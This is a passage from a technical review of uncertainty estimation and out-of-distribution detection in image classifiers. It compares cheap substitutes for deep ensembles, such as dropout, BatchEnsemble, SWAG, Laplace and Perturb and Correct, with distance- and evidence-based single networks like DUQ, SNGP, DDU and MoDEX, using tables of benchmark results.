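Dropout saves training and storage but not inference. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports a log loss of 0.222 for one ordinary network, 0.181 for a dropout network with 200 passes, and 0.175 for two ordinary networks with only two passes. Fewer dropout passes would probably have given most of the gain, but a second network is still the better choice if one more training run is feasible.

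Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the dropout rate controls both how strongly training is regularized and how much the predictions vary afterward. The rate that gives the most accurate classifier may therefore be a poor one for measuring uncertainty. They also describe a version that needs less computation because it uses dropout only at the final layer, so the system computes the features once and repeats only the last step. This version improves on a plain softmax but recovers only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network.

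### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba introduced a way for members to share nearly all their weights in *BatchEnsemble* (2020). Each layer has one shared weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top), \qquad \text{so} \qquad W_i x = r_i \circ \bigl(W (s_i \circ x)\bigr),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Each member thus scales the layer's inputs, applies the shared matrix and scales the outputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. *Batch-Ensemble Stochastic Neural Networks for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives the overhead for four members of a ResNet-32 as 10%, compared with 300% for four separate networks.

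This saving restricts how the members can differ. If a member doubles the weight of one input relative to another for one unit, it has to do the same for every unit in the layer. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the restriction matters in practice. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, used house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images, and scored each image by MSP. The AUROC margins are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

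| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | House numbers accepted (%) | Mutual information on house numbers | Training (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1 | 89.3 ± 2.4 | 31.8 | – | 15 |
| Dropout, four passes | 93.6 | 88.4 ± 0.9 | 32.4 | 0.122 | 18 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 93.8 | 88.8 ± 2.0 | 29.7 | 0.010 | 61 |
| Full ensemble of four | 95.2 | 92.4 ± 1.1 | 19.9 | 0.277 | 75 |

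Only the full ensemble clearly reduced the share of house-number images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, and the method saved little training time because each image went through the network once per member. Splitting each batch among the members would be faster, but each member would see only a quarter of the images in each pass through the data.

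The dropout result is weaker evidence against dropout in general, because Zamyatin and colleagues used dropout only at test time. A network trained with dropout would be better adapted to missing units.

In a second experiment, with small networks trained on handwritten digits, the weights of the BatchEnsemble members pointed in almost the same direction. The members chose the same class for nearly every image, even pictures of clothing. Zamyatin and colleagues also tried a version that varies the convolution filters themselves, and its AUROC on house numbers rose to 91.1%. But each member needs six extra numbers for every filter of nine weights, so four members take almost as much storage as four full networks.

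Wen and colleagues reported better results with larger networks and much longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that gain came from the networks' capacity, but they have not tested how much the members differ at that scale. The starting values of $r_i$ and $s_i$ may matter too. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution centered on 1. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also considers random values of +1 and −1, which flip the sign of about half the shared weights in each member, so the members start much further apart. It also gives each member its own batch normalization, following an earlier recommendation.

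### MIMO and packed ensembles

MIMO, short for multi-input multi-output, trains one network to classify several images at once. With three members, the first layer receives three images stacked together, and the network ends in three final layers, one for each image. The three training images are unrelated, so each final layer learns to ignore the other two images, and the network develops partly separate paths. At test time, the network receives three copies of the same image, and its three predictions are averaged. Only the first and last layers grow, so running the whole ensemble takes about as much computation as one pass through a single network. But the paths share one network's capacity, which makes the method less suitable for small networks.

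Packed ensembles split each layer's channels into groups and connect each group only to its counterpart in the next layer, so that several thin networks, the ensemble's members, run side by side as one. Splitting a layer of 512 inputs and 512 outputs into four groups leaves four blocks of 128 × 128 weights, a quarter of the original number. The width of each group can then be doubled, which restores the original number. The members share no weights and start from different random values, as in a full ensemble, but each is smaller than a full ensemble's member.

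### SWAG and the Laplace approximation

Two other methods start from a single trained network and sample many sets of weights close to its own. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) uses the path that the weights take during further training:

1. Continue training at a constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a region of low loss.
2. Save the weights after every epoch.
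3. Compute the average $\bar\theta$ of the saved weights and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how they varied.
4. Draw sets of weights from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\bar\theta, \Sigma)$, run the image through each resulting network and average the probabilities.

A full covariance matrix for millions of weights would be far too large, so SWAG approximates it from the individual variances and the last few saved copies of the network. However, Jordahn and colleagues kept 100 copies for most of their networks, which takes many times the storage of a five-network ensemble.

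The Laplace approximation needs no further training. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and samples from

$$\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, H^{-1}),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, including the penalty on large weights. A weight varies little if changing it would quickly raise the loss, and more if the loss is nearly flat. For the 11.17 million weights of a ResNet-18, $H$ would have about 125 trillion entries. The last layer for ten classes has only 5,130 weights, so its matrix has about 26 million entries, which is manageable. The usual shortcut is therefore to sample only the last layer.

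With last-layer Laplace, a class's logit has variance $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the image's feature vector and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of that class's weights. The variance is high when the features point in directions that were rare in training, and averaging over sampled last layers then lowers the confidence. But if an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, they get identical predictions however many last layers the system samples. Pearce and colleagues found that this overlap in features limits every score computed from one network's final features.

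### Why samples around one solution tend to agree

Dropout, SWAG and Laplace all produce variants of one trained network. Fort and colleagues found that such variants disagreed much less on images of house numbers than networks trained from different starting weights did. One reason is that the variants must stay accurate on familiar images. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the changes to the network small, which leaves most of its learned features in place.

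This matters most for unfamiliar images that the original network classifies with high confidence. Suppose a network with two classes, truck and bird, is shown a house number and its "truck" logit is 6 higher than its "bird" logit, which gives "truck" a confidence of 99.8%. If networks sampled near it have logit gaps of 5.5, 6 and 6.5, their average confidence is still 99.7%. A separately trained network whose "bird" logit is 1 higher gives "truck" only 27%, and averaging it with the original lowers the confidence to 63%.

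The difference matters less when the original network is already unsure about an unfamiliar image, because its own score is enough to reject the image. It also matters less for calibration on familiar images, where a modest reduction in confidence can be enough.

### Perturb and Correct

Samples around one solution could differ more if the changes were large but had little effect on familiar images. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds an ensemble this way from a finished network:

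1. Choose a hidden layer and add a large random change to its weights.
2. Run a set of training images through the changed layer.
3. Refit the next layer so that, on these images, its output stays close to what it was before the change.
4. Repeat with new random changes, then average the members' probabilities and use the entropy as the score.

If $h(x)$ and $\tilde h(x)$ are the outputs of the hidden layer before and after the change, and $W_0$ and $b_0$ are the next layer's original weights and offsets, the refitting step finds

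$$\min_{W,b} \sum_x \bigl\lVert W\tilde h(x) + b - (W_0 h(x) + b_0)\bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_0\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert b - b_0\rVert^2.$$

The last two terms keep the new layer close to the old one. The fit is ordinary least squares with a penalty, so it needs no labels or gradient training.

For example, suppose a unit receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that are always equal on familiar images, and passes on $a$. One member changes the unit to pass on $a + 0.5b$, which is $1.5a$ on familiar images, so the next layer learns to divide by 1.5. Another member passes on $a - 0.5b$, and its next layer learns to multiply by 2. Both members give the original answer on every familiar image. On an unfamiliar image with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, they give 0.67 and 2. But if the two inputs are also equal on an unfamiliar image, the members still agree, so Quint does not expect every unfamiliar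 image to cause disagreement.

Quint compared the method with others on CIFAR-10, using the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets and starting from three separately trained ResNet-18 networks. All values are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 95.77 | 88.97 ± 0.69 | 93.04 ± 0.95 |
| SWAG | 95.37 | 90.03 ± 0.15 | 94.19 ± 1.03 |
| Perturb and Correct, 50 members | 95.59 | 91.55 ± 0.13 | 95.09 ± 0.50 |
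| Full ensemble of five | 96.56 | 91.10 ± 0.03 | 94.63 ± 0.14 |

Perturb and Correct was slightly better than the five separately trained networks at detecting unfamiliar images, although its lead on far-OOD images was within the spread. It also outperformed the two methods that sample near the trained weights. So an ensemble can be useful even when its members share a starting network. The full ensemble was about one point more accurate on familiar images, and none of the substitutes gave a similar improvement.

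Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and building the 50 members took at most about 100 more. Storage stayed at 43 MiB, compared with 980 MiB for SWAG, because the system can regenerate the members when it needs them. The method saves training time and storage, but each prediction takes more computation because 50 members need ten times as many passes as the five full networks.

On ImageNet, Quint avoided most of this computation by randomly changing only the last block of a pretrained vision transformer. The 20 members share everything before that block, and speed fell only from 100.4 to 98.4 images per second. Compared with the original network's MSP, AUROC rose from 73.5% to 76.5% on near-OOD images and from 86.0% to 87.9% on far-OOD ones. Without the correction step, the same random changes made detection worse than MSP. The test did not include a full ensemble, and a post-hoc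 score based on distance from the class averages in feature space did better than Quint's method, at 78.8% and 92.6%. Quint's procedure was also finalized after some detection results were known, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

The size of the random change must be set carefully. On CIFAR-10, doubling it from the chosen value cut accuracy to about 35%. A builder can detect this drop by testing on held-out familiar images, which is also how Quint chose the settings.

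### Last-layer ensembles

A last-layer ensemble computes an image's features once and passes them to many final layers, or heads. For a ResNet-18 and ten classes, 32 heads add about 164,000 weights, or 1.5% of the network. Making the heads differ is difficult because, on fixed features, the cross-entropy of a single linear layer is convex. It has no separate local minima, so training leads heads with different starting weights toward the same solution.

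Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, compare two remedies. One penalizes heads whose weights point in similar directions. The other gives each head a small hidden layer with $D$ units and penalizes correlations between the outputs of these layers. With $K$ heads and $N$ images, they collect the centered outputs in a matrix $Z$ and add a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{KD}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}Z^\top Z - I \right\rVert_F^2$$

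to the cross-entropy. The penalty is zero when every unit has a variance of one and no two units are correlated. It acts on what the heads compute, whereas heads with different weights can still compute much the same thing.

In one test, a small network learned five CIFAR-10 classes. The other five classes served as near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) images, and images of house numbers served as far-OOD. Each ensemble had ten members and used mutual information as its score, while the single network used maximum softmax probability (MSP).

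| Method | Variance between members (× 10⁻³) | ECE (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | – | 11.9 | 62.3 | 72.3 |
| Ten heads, weight penalty | 0.05 | 13.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| Ten heads, covariance penalty | 9.3 | 9.0 | 59.1 | 60.5 |
| Full ensemble of ten | 22.1 | 3.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 |

The covariance penalty gave the heads much of the full ensemble's diversity and improved calibration, but made detection worse. Even with ten full networks, mutual information did worse than one network's MSP on house numbers, which fits the earlier evidence that it is a weak score.

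Gillis, Spadon and colleagues attribute the poor detection to the small network's weak features. On a stronger ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes, 32 heads with the covariance penalty reached AUROCs of 85.8% on near-OOD and 91.2% on far-OOD images, compared with 84.3% and 89.2% for the weight penalty. The covariance results are about the same as the MSP of the original network (85.9% and 90.9%) and below the nearest-neighbor score (88.7% and 93.4%). At eight times the best penalty strength, the AUROCs fell to 76.5% and 83.3%.

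### Bayesian networks for small training sets

A Bayesian neural network can also learn its distribution over the weights during training. In the common variational version, each weight has a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of values to learn. Training minimizes the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from a prior, the distribution assumed before training. With few training images, many different sets of weights fit equally well, and a single network uses only one of them. Averaging predictions over the learned distribution keeps more of the uncertainty about which weights are right.

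*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) trained Bayesian neural networks on small samples of handwritten digits and drew 500 sets of weights for each prediction. The table gives the mean AUROC over four unfamiliar data sets, with entropy as the score.

| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary / Bayesian (%) | Mean AUROC, ordinary / Bayesian (%) |
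|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2 / 92.6 | 46.8 / 85.8 |
| 1,000 | 88.3 / 95.2 | 73.3 / 91.8 |
| 5,000 | 97.0 / 97.9 | 79.4 / 95.6 |

With 500 images, the ordinary network was on average no better than guessing. Some of the gain probably comes from better regularization, because the Bayesian networks were also more accurate and Raina and Schmah had tuned the prior. Raina and Schmah did not test a full ensemble, which might have produced part of the same gain.

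Pretraining removes most of the Bayesian network's advantage. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and networks pretrained on ImageNet, the mean AUROC of entropy was 91.2% for the Bayesian network and 90.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The highest logit worked better, at 92.6% for the Bayesian network (with logits averaged over its samples) and 90.7% for the ordinary network. Mutual information averaged only 68.7%.

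### Ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks

A full ensemble covers several separate solutions, and SWAG or Laplace describes the region around each one, so combining them might give the benefits of both. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by training 30 networks for each data set and building ensembles of up to 20, with and without sampling around each member. Their results on familiar CIFAR-100 images are given below as log loss / ECE in percent, and lower is better for both.

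| Networks | Ordinary | With SWAG | With last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 / 6.6 | 0.960 / 2.0 | 0.997 / 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.799 / 3.4 | 0.802 / 6.3 | 0.813 / 6.4 |
| 20 | 0.755 / 4.9 | 0.772 / 7.9 | 0.779 / 8.2 |

Sampling helped a single network, but with five or more networks the ordinary ensemble gave better probabilities on familiar images. Accuracy hardly differed, and with 20 networks it was 79.2% for both the ordinary and Laplace ensembles and 79.4% for SWAG. The SWAG and Laplace ensembles still detected unfamiliar images better, but with ten or more networks the margin was very small.

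A likely cause is that Jordahn and colleagues tuned each member separately, since averaging well-calibrated members tends to make an ensemble underconfident. In line with this, reducing the spread of the samples around each member improved the log loss in almost every case they tried. Drawing more than 200 samples did not help, since the results had leveled off by then.

### When each substitute is a sensible choice

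If the budget covers several training runs and passes, a full ensemble is the safer choice, because it also improves accuracy. Otherwise:

- Monte Carlo dropout suits a network that already trained with dropout, when storage is tight and several passes per image are affordable.
- BatchEnsemble makes sense only if storage is the main limit and the builder has checked that the members really differ.
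- MIMO and packed ensembles are worth trying when each image allows only one pass and the builder can train from scratch. One ordinary network of the same size is the fair comparison.
- SWAG is an option when one training run can continue for longer but a second is out of reach, and when storage and inference are cheap.
- Last-layer Laplace suits a finished network that needs better-calibrated probabilities at little cost. Jordahn and colleagues recommend it when memory allows only a few ensemble members.
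- Last-layer ensembles suit a network with strong features when the system cannot keep the training features for a nearest-neighbor search. If detection is the only goal, the network's own MSP may do just as well.
- Perturb and Correct suits a finished network whose training images are still available, preferably with the change in a late layer so that inference stays cheap.
- Variational Bayesian networks are most promising with at most a few thousand training images and no suitable pretrained network.

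## Single networks that measure distance or evidence

Most substitutes for an ensemble still average several predictions, but other designs train one network to estimate, in a single pass, how well the training data cover an image. Some measure how far the image lies from the training images, and others output the amount of evidence for each class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) identifies the lack of any ensembling or sampling as the main attraction of two distance-based designs, DUQ and DDU. The drawback is that the builder has to change the network or its training.

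### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

An ordinary final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. The confidence therefore depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes, not on how far they are from the training images, as Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. Suppose an image gives the logits (1, 0, 0), so its top probability is 58%. Features ten times as large in the same direction give (10, 0, 0) and a top probability of 99.99%, even if they resemble nothing in the training set. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for networks built from the common ReLU units, multiplying an input by a large enough number can bring the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

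Pearce and colleagues doubt that this matters much for photographs, whose pixel values have fixed limits. They attribute more of the lost AUROC to overlapping features.

Training several networks doesn't always make a classifier uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble on points forming two interlocking crescents. All the networks learned nearly the same diagonal boundary between the classes, so the ensemble was uncertain along that boundary and confident everywhere else, including far from any training point.

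### Feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the term feature collapse for when a network maps unfamiliar images onto the features of familiar ones. For example, a network trained only to separate dogs from trucks could do so by detecting wheels, and a horse might then produce the same features as a dog.

Ordinary training encourages this, because discarding irrelevant details can improve accuracy. In an example from the same paper, each input has two measurements, both usually near zero, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second, so it treats (1, 1000) like (1, 0). A doctor would want a warning if the second number were a medical measurement, but the classifier would be right to ignore it if it were the temperature on a distant planet. You can't tell from the labels alone which case applies, and forcing a network to respond to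 every change can make it less accurate.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues set two conditions for a network whose uncertainty follows distance. The output layer must become less sure as the features move away from those of the training images, and the layers before it must roughly preserve distances between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le L_2\, d(x,x'),$$

where $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $0 < L_1 < L_2$. The lower limit prevents collapse, since different inputs must have different features. The upper limit stops small, meaningless pixel changes from moving the features a long way.

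### DUQ: distance to class centers

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' design, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax layer with one learned center per class:

1. Compute the image's features $f(x)$ with an ordinary network.
2. For each class $c$, multiply the features by the class's own learned matrix $W_c$ and compare the result with the center $e_c$, a vector of length $n$:
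$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$
3. Predict the class with the highest $K_c$.
4. Use $1-\max_c K_c(x)$ as the rejection score, the form given in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024).

Training pushes $K_c$ toward 1 for the true class and toward 0 for the others, while each center is a running average of its class's features. $\sigma$ controls how quickly $K_c$ falls with distance. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an average squared difference of 0.002 per coordinate gives $K_c = 0.90$, and one of 0.05 gives 0.08. The $K_c$ values for the different classes don't have to sum to one, so the network can give every class a value near zero.

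To counter feature collapse, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Bigl\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Bigr\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the image. A penalty only on large gradients would still let the network give all images the same output, so this one also penalizes gradients that are too small. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this explanation speculative, because the network could still be insensitive to changes in directions that the gradient doesn't cover.

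In their 2020 tests the penalty made a clear difference with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images:

| Method | AUROC (%) | Training time per epoch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 90.6 | 21 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 86.1 | 27 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 92.7 | 103 |
| Ensemble of five | 93.3 | 105 |

DUQ came close to the ensemble of five networks and took about as long to train, but was about four times as fast to use. The penalty lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. On an easier task, with pictures of clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar images, DUQ did much better than the ensemble (95.5% against 86.1%). The penalty mattered little there, since DUQ reached 94.8% without it.

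Choosing the weight $\lambda$ does not require unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the value at which DUQ's score best separated right answers from wrong ones on validation images.

DUQ's single score does not distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that an image halfway between two centers can seem far from both, because $K_c$ falls quickly with distance. A system that uses this score may therefore reject familiar but ambiguous images.

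### SNGP: spectral normalization and a Gaussian-process layer

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which treats the two conditions separately.

Spectral normalization is meant to preserve distances in the hidden layers. After each training step, it estimates the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector and scales the weights down if this exceeds a limit $c$. The method relies on residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input instead of replacing it. If the correction can change a distance by at most a factor $\alpha < 1$, then

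$$\lVert x + g(x) - x' - g(x')\rVert \ge (1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

so the block cannot map two different inputs to the same point.

The guarantee weakens with depth. Ten blocks can shrink a distance to as little as 35% of its original size when $\alpha = 0.1$, and to as little as 0.1% when $\alpha = 0.5$. The guarantee also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, but classifiers reduce an image to a much shorter vector. Liu, Padhy and colleagues therefore aim to preserve distances only approximately and tune $c$ on validation data, because too strict a limit restricts what the network can learn.

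The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a model that becomes unsure where it has seen no training examples:

1. Convert the features into $\phi(x) = \sqrt{2s^2/D}\,\cos(Wh(x)+b)$, where $s$ sets the scale, $D$ is the number of new features, and $W$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed.
2. Learn the weights that turn $\phi(x)$ into logits.
3. In the last epoch, apply the Laplace approximation to these weights, which gives a covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
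4. For a new image, compute the variance $v(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$, which is high for unusual features, as in last-layer Laplace.
5. Divide the logits by $\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v(x)}$ and apply softmax.

The variance acts as a separate temperature for each image. With logits (4, 0, 0) and zero variance, the confidence is 96.5%. A variance of 7.6 halves the logits and lowers the confidence to 79%. The cosine keeps $\phi$ within fixed limits, so very large features alone can't make the network more confident about an unfamiliar image.

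Liu, Padhy and colleagues tested each part separately, using a large residual network and the MSP as the score. All values are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | AUROC, SVHN / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100: accuracy | AUROC, SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95.8 | 94.6 / 89.3 | 80.4 | 79.9 / 79.5 |
| Spectral normalization only | 96.0 | 94.5 / 89.4 | 80.5 | 79.8 / 79.3 |
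| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.8 | 96.4 / 90.2 | 80.3 | 83.5 / 79.7 |
| SNGP (both) | 95.7 | 96.0 / 90.2 | 80.3 | 84.6 / 79.8 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 96.4 | 94.7 / 91.4 | 82.5 | 81.2 / 81.4 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 96.4 | 96.7 / 92.0 | 82.5 | 83.8 / 81.9 |

SNGP beat ten ordinary networks on house numbers but lost to them on the harder near-OOD images, and it was less accurate. Nearly all of its gain came from its Gaussian-process output layer. Adding spectral normalization changed the results by no more than the variation between runs, which gives little support to the idea that it prevents harmful feature collapse in photographs. Spectral normalization seemed to matter more in a text task, where a language model had to recognize requests outside 150 known services. AUROC on that task was 94.1% with the Gaussian-process layer alone and 96.9% with both parts.

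SNGP's results also depend on the choice of score. Replacing the MSP with the Dempster–Shafer score raised its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 96.0% to 98.4%. Like energy, the Dempster–Shafer score depends on the overall size of the logits. The ensemble in the table also used the MSP, which is not its best score.

### DDU: a density fitted to the features

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax layer and adds a second score. The builder trains a residual network with spectral normalization, then computes the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the features for each class. With $\pi_c$ as the share of training images in class $c$, the score for a new image with features $z$ is

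$$S(x) = -\log \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

A high score means that few training images had similar features. *probly* (2026) describes this score as a measure of unfamiliarity and the softmax entropy as a measure of ambiguity.

Suppose a network has one feature and two equally common classes, with means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1 each. An image at 0 has a softmax confidence of 50%, but its density score is low, at 1.4, because many training images lie nearby. An image at 8 has a confidence of almost 100% and a density score of 26. A threshold on the density score would therefore reject only the image at 8, while a threshold on confidence would reject only the image at 0.

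*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports that its method, DDU, matched a deep ensemble and outperformed SNGP and DUQ on several benchmarks. Part of this success may not require special training, since Pearce and colleagues' density score also beat softmax entropy on ordinary networks. DDU adds spectral normalization, which is meant to keep unfamiliar images out of high-density regions.

### Evidential and prior networks

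Softmax gives one set of probabilities. An evidential network, a design that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, gives a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. It outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution with

$$\mu_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{A}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{A+1}, \qquad A = \sum_k \alpha_k.$$

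The averages $\mu_k$ serve as the predicted probabilities, and the total $A$ indicates how much evidence supports them. A common unfamiliarity score is $K/A$, where $K$ is the number of classes. It equals 1 when there is no evidence, meaning every $\alpha_k$ is 1.

Take three images and three classes:

| Image | $\alpha$ | Predicted probabilities | $A$ | $K/A$ | Standard deviation of $p_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
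| Clear | (28, 1, 1) | (0.93, 0.03, 0.03) | 30 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguous | (10, 10, 10) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 30 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Unfamiliar | (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 3 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

The ambiguous and unfamiliar images have the same predicted probabilities, so MSP and entropy cannot tell them apart, but the total evidence can.

The idea is close to the energy score. If a network sets $\alpha_k = e^{f_k(x)}$, the predicted probabilities equal the softmax probabilities, and $\log A$ is minus the energy. The two methods differ in training, because cross-entropy on softmax probabilities does not depend on the overall level of the logits, while an evidential loss depends on it directly.

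Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, also output a Dirichlet distribution, but they are trained with an explicit target for unfamiliar images. The target for a familiar image has high evidence for the true class, such as (101, 1, 1), while the target for an image from a separate outlier set is flat, such as (1, 1, 1). Training therefore requires outlier images, and the evidence is most reliable for new images that resemble those outliers.

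### What the learned evidence measures

An evidential network trained without outlier images learns only from class labels. A label identifies what a picture shows, such as a dog, but not how much evidence the network should assign to that class. Several papers since 2022 have therefore questioned whether the learned evidence measures the network's lack of knowledge at all.

The loss shows why. One common choice is the expected squared error between the label and a set of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution:

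$$\sum_k (y_k-\mu_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{A+1},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. For the clear image above, this is 0.0108 if the first class is right. Multiplying every $\alpha_k$ by ten leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but lowers the loss to 0.0071. The network can therefore reduce its loss by claiming more evidence, even though it has seen no more images. Extra penalty terms hold the evidence down, so its level depends partly on how the builder weights them.

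Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, accept this objection for their own evidential network, MoDEX. They say its uncertainty signal arises from the model's assumptions, as it does in DUQ and SNGP. In their experiments, the signal also depended heavily on the training loss. When they removed two regularization terms, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.5% to 91.6%, but their measure of detection on images of house numbers fell from 91.6% to 79.5% and varied by 11 points between runs.

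One reply is that rejection needs only a useful ranking of images, which the evidence can provide even if its absolute level does not correctly measure missing knowledge. Another is to tie the evidence to where the training images lie, as posterior networks do by fitting a density to the features. In the CIFAR-10 results that Yoon and Kim collected, however, a posterior network detected new images about as well as a plain evidential network.

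Yoon and Kim also checked whether MoDEX becomes more certain as it learns from more data, which standard evidential networks can fail to do. They trained it on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and its average uncertainty on a fixed test set fell as the training set grew. This answers part of the objection, but the test images were all familiar, so the result doesn't show that the uncertainty stays high for a new class.

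### MoDEX and an ensemble of five

MoDEX (mixture of Dirichlet experts) gives every class its own Dirichlet distribution and mixes them:

$$p(\pi \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k(x)\, \mathrm{Dir}\bigl(\pi \mid \alpha(x)+\tau_k(x)\,e_k\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ is a set of class probabilities and $e_k$ is a vector with a one for class $k$ and zeros elsewhere. All the distributions share the evidence $\alpha(x)$, and the one for class $k$ adds $\tau_k(x)$ in favor of its own class. The weights $\omega_k(x)$ reflect how plausible each class is for the image. The network computes all three sets of numbers in one pass, with 0.9% more parameters than a plain evidential network in the CIFAR-10 tests.

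The rejection score is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. It is high if the individual distributions are spread out, which indicates little evidence, or if plausible distributions disagree, much as the members of an ensemble can.

Yoon and Kim compared MoDEX with five separately trained networks on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUPR, SVHN (%) | AUPR, CIFAR-100 (%) | Time per batch of 64 (ms) |
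|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 92.55 | 84.77 ± 1.4 | 89.15 ± 0.2 | 34.9 |
| MoDEX | 92.46 | 91.58 ± 0.4 | 89.28 ± 0.3 | 13.9 |

AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, here with familiar images as the positive group. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the proportion of familiar images in the test. Random guessing gives 50% for CIFAR-100 but 28% for house numbers, because the house-number test has 26,032 unfamiliar images and 10,000 familiar ones. The two columns therefore cannot be compared with each other or with the AUROCs above.

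MoDEX clearly outperformed the ensemble on house numbers and matched it on the near-OOD images, using well under half the computing time. The comparison may understate the ensemble's performance, though, because Yoon and Kim's detection tests use epistemic uncertainty. For an ensemble, that normally means disagreement among its members, which Xia and Bouganis found much less effective than averaged energy.

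The underlying network also limits the result. MoDEX's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 87.5%, about the same as the 88.0% that an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches with MSP on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. Yoon and Kim used an older architecture, VGG-16, so switching to a stronger network might have improved AUROC as much as the new output layer did.

The choice of evidential design can also affect accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a plain evidential network classified only 45.9% of the images correctly, compared with 65.9% for a dropout network and 75.9% for MoDEX. The plain version is therefore a poor choice for tasks with many classes, even if its evidence identifies unfamiliar images well.

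### ImageNet scale

Gillis and Trappenberg rank DUQ and DDU among the best low-compute methods for detecting unfamiliar images, but still consider deep ensembles the gold standard. Most of the results above come from small images and at most 100 classes, and there is less evidence for larger tasks.

SNGP's accuracy has scaled best. Using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Liu, Padhy and colleagues measured an accuracy of 76.1% for SNGP, 76.2% for the ordinary network and 77.9% for an ensemble of ten. SNGP's calibration error was 1.3%, lower than the ordinary network's 3.2% and the ensemble's 1.7%. These tests used only ordinary and corrupted pictures of the known classes, so they don't measure how well SNGP rejects pictures of new classes.

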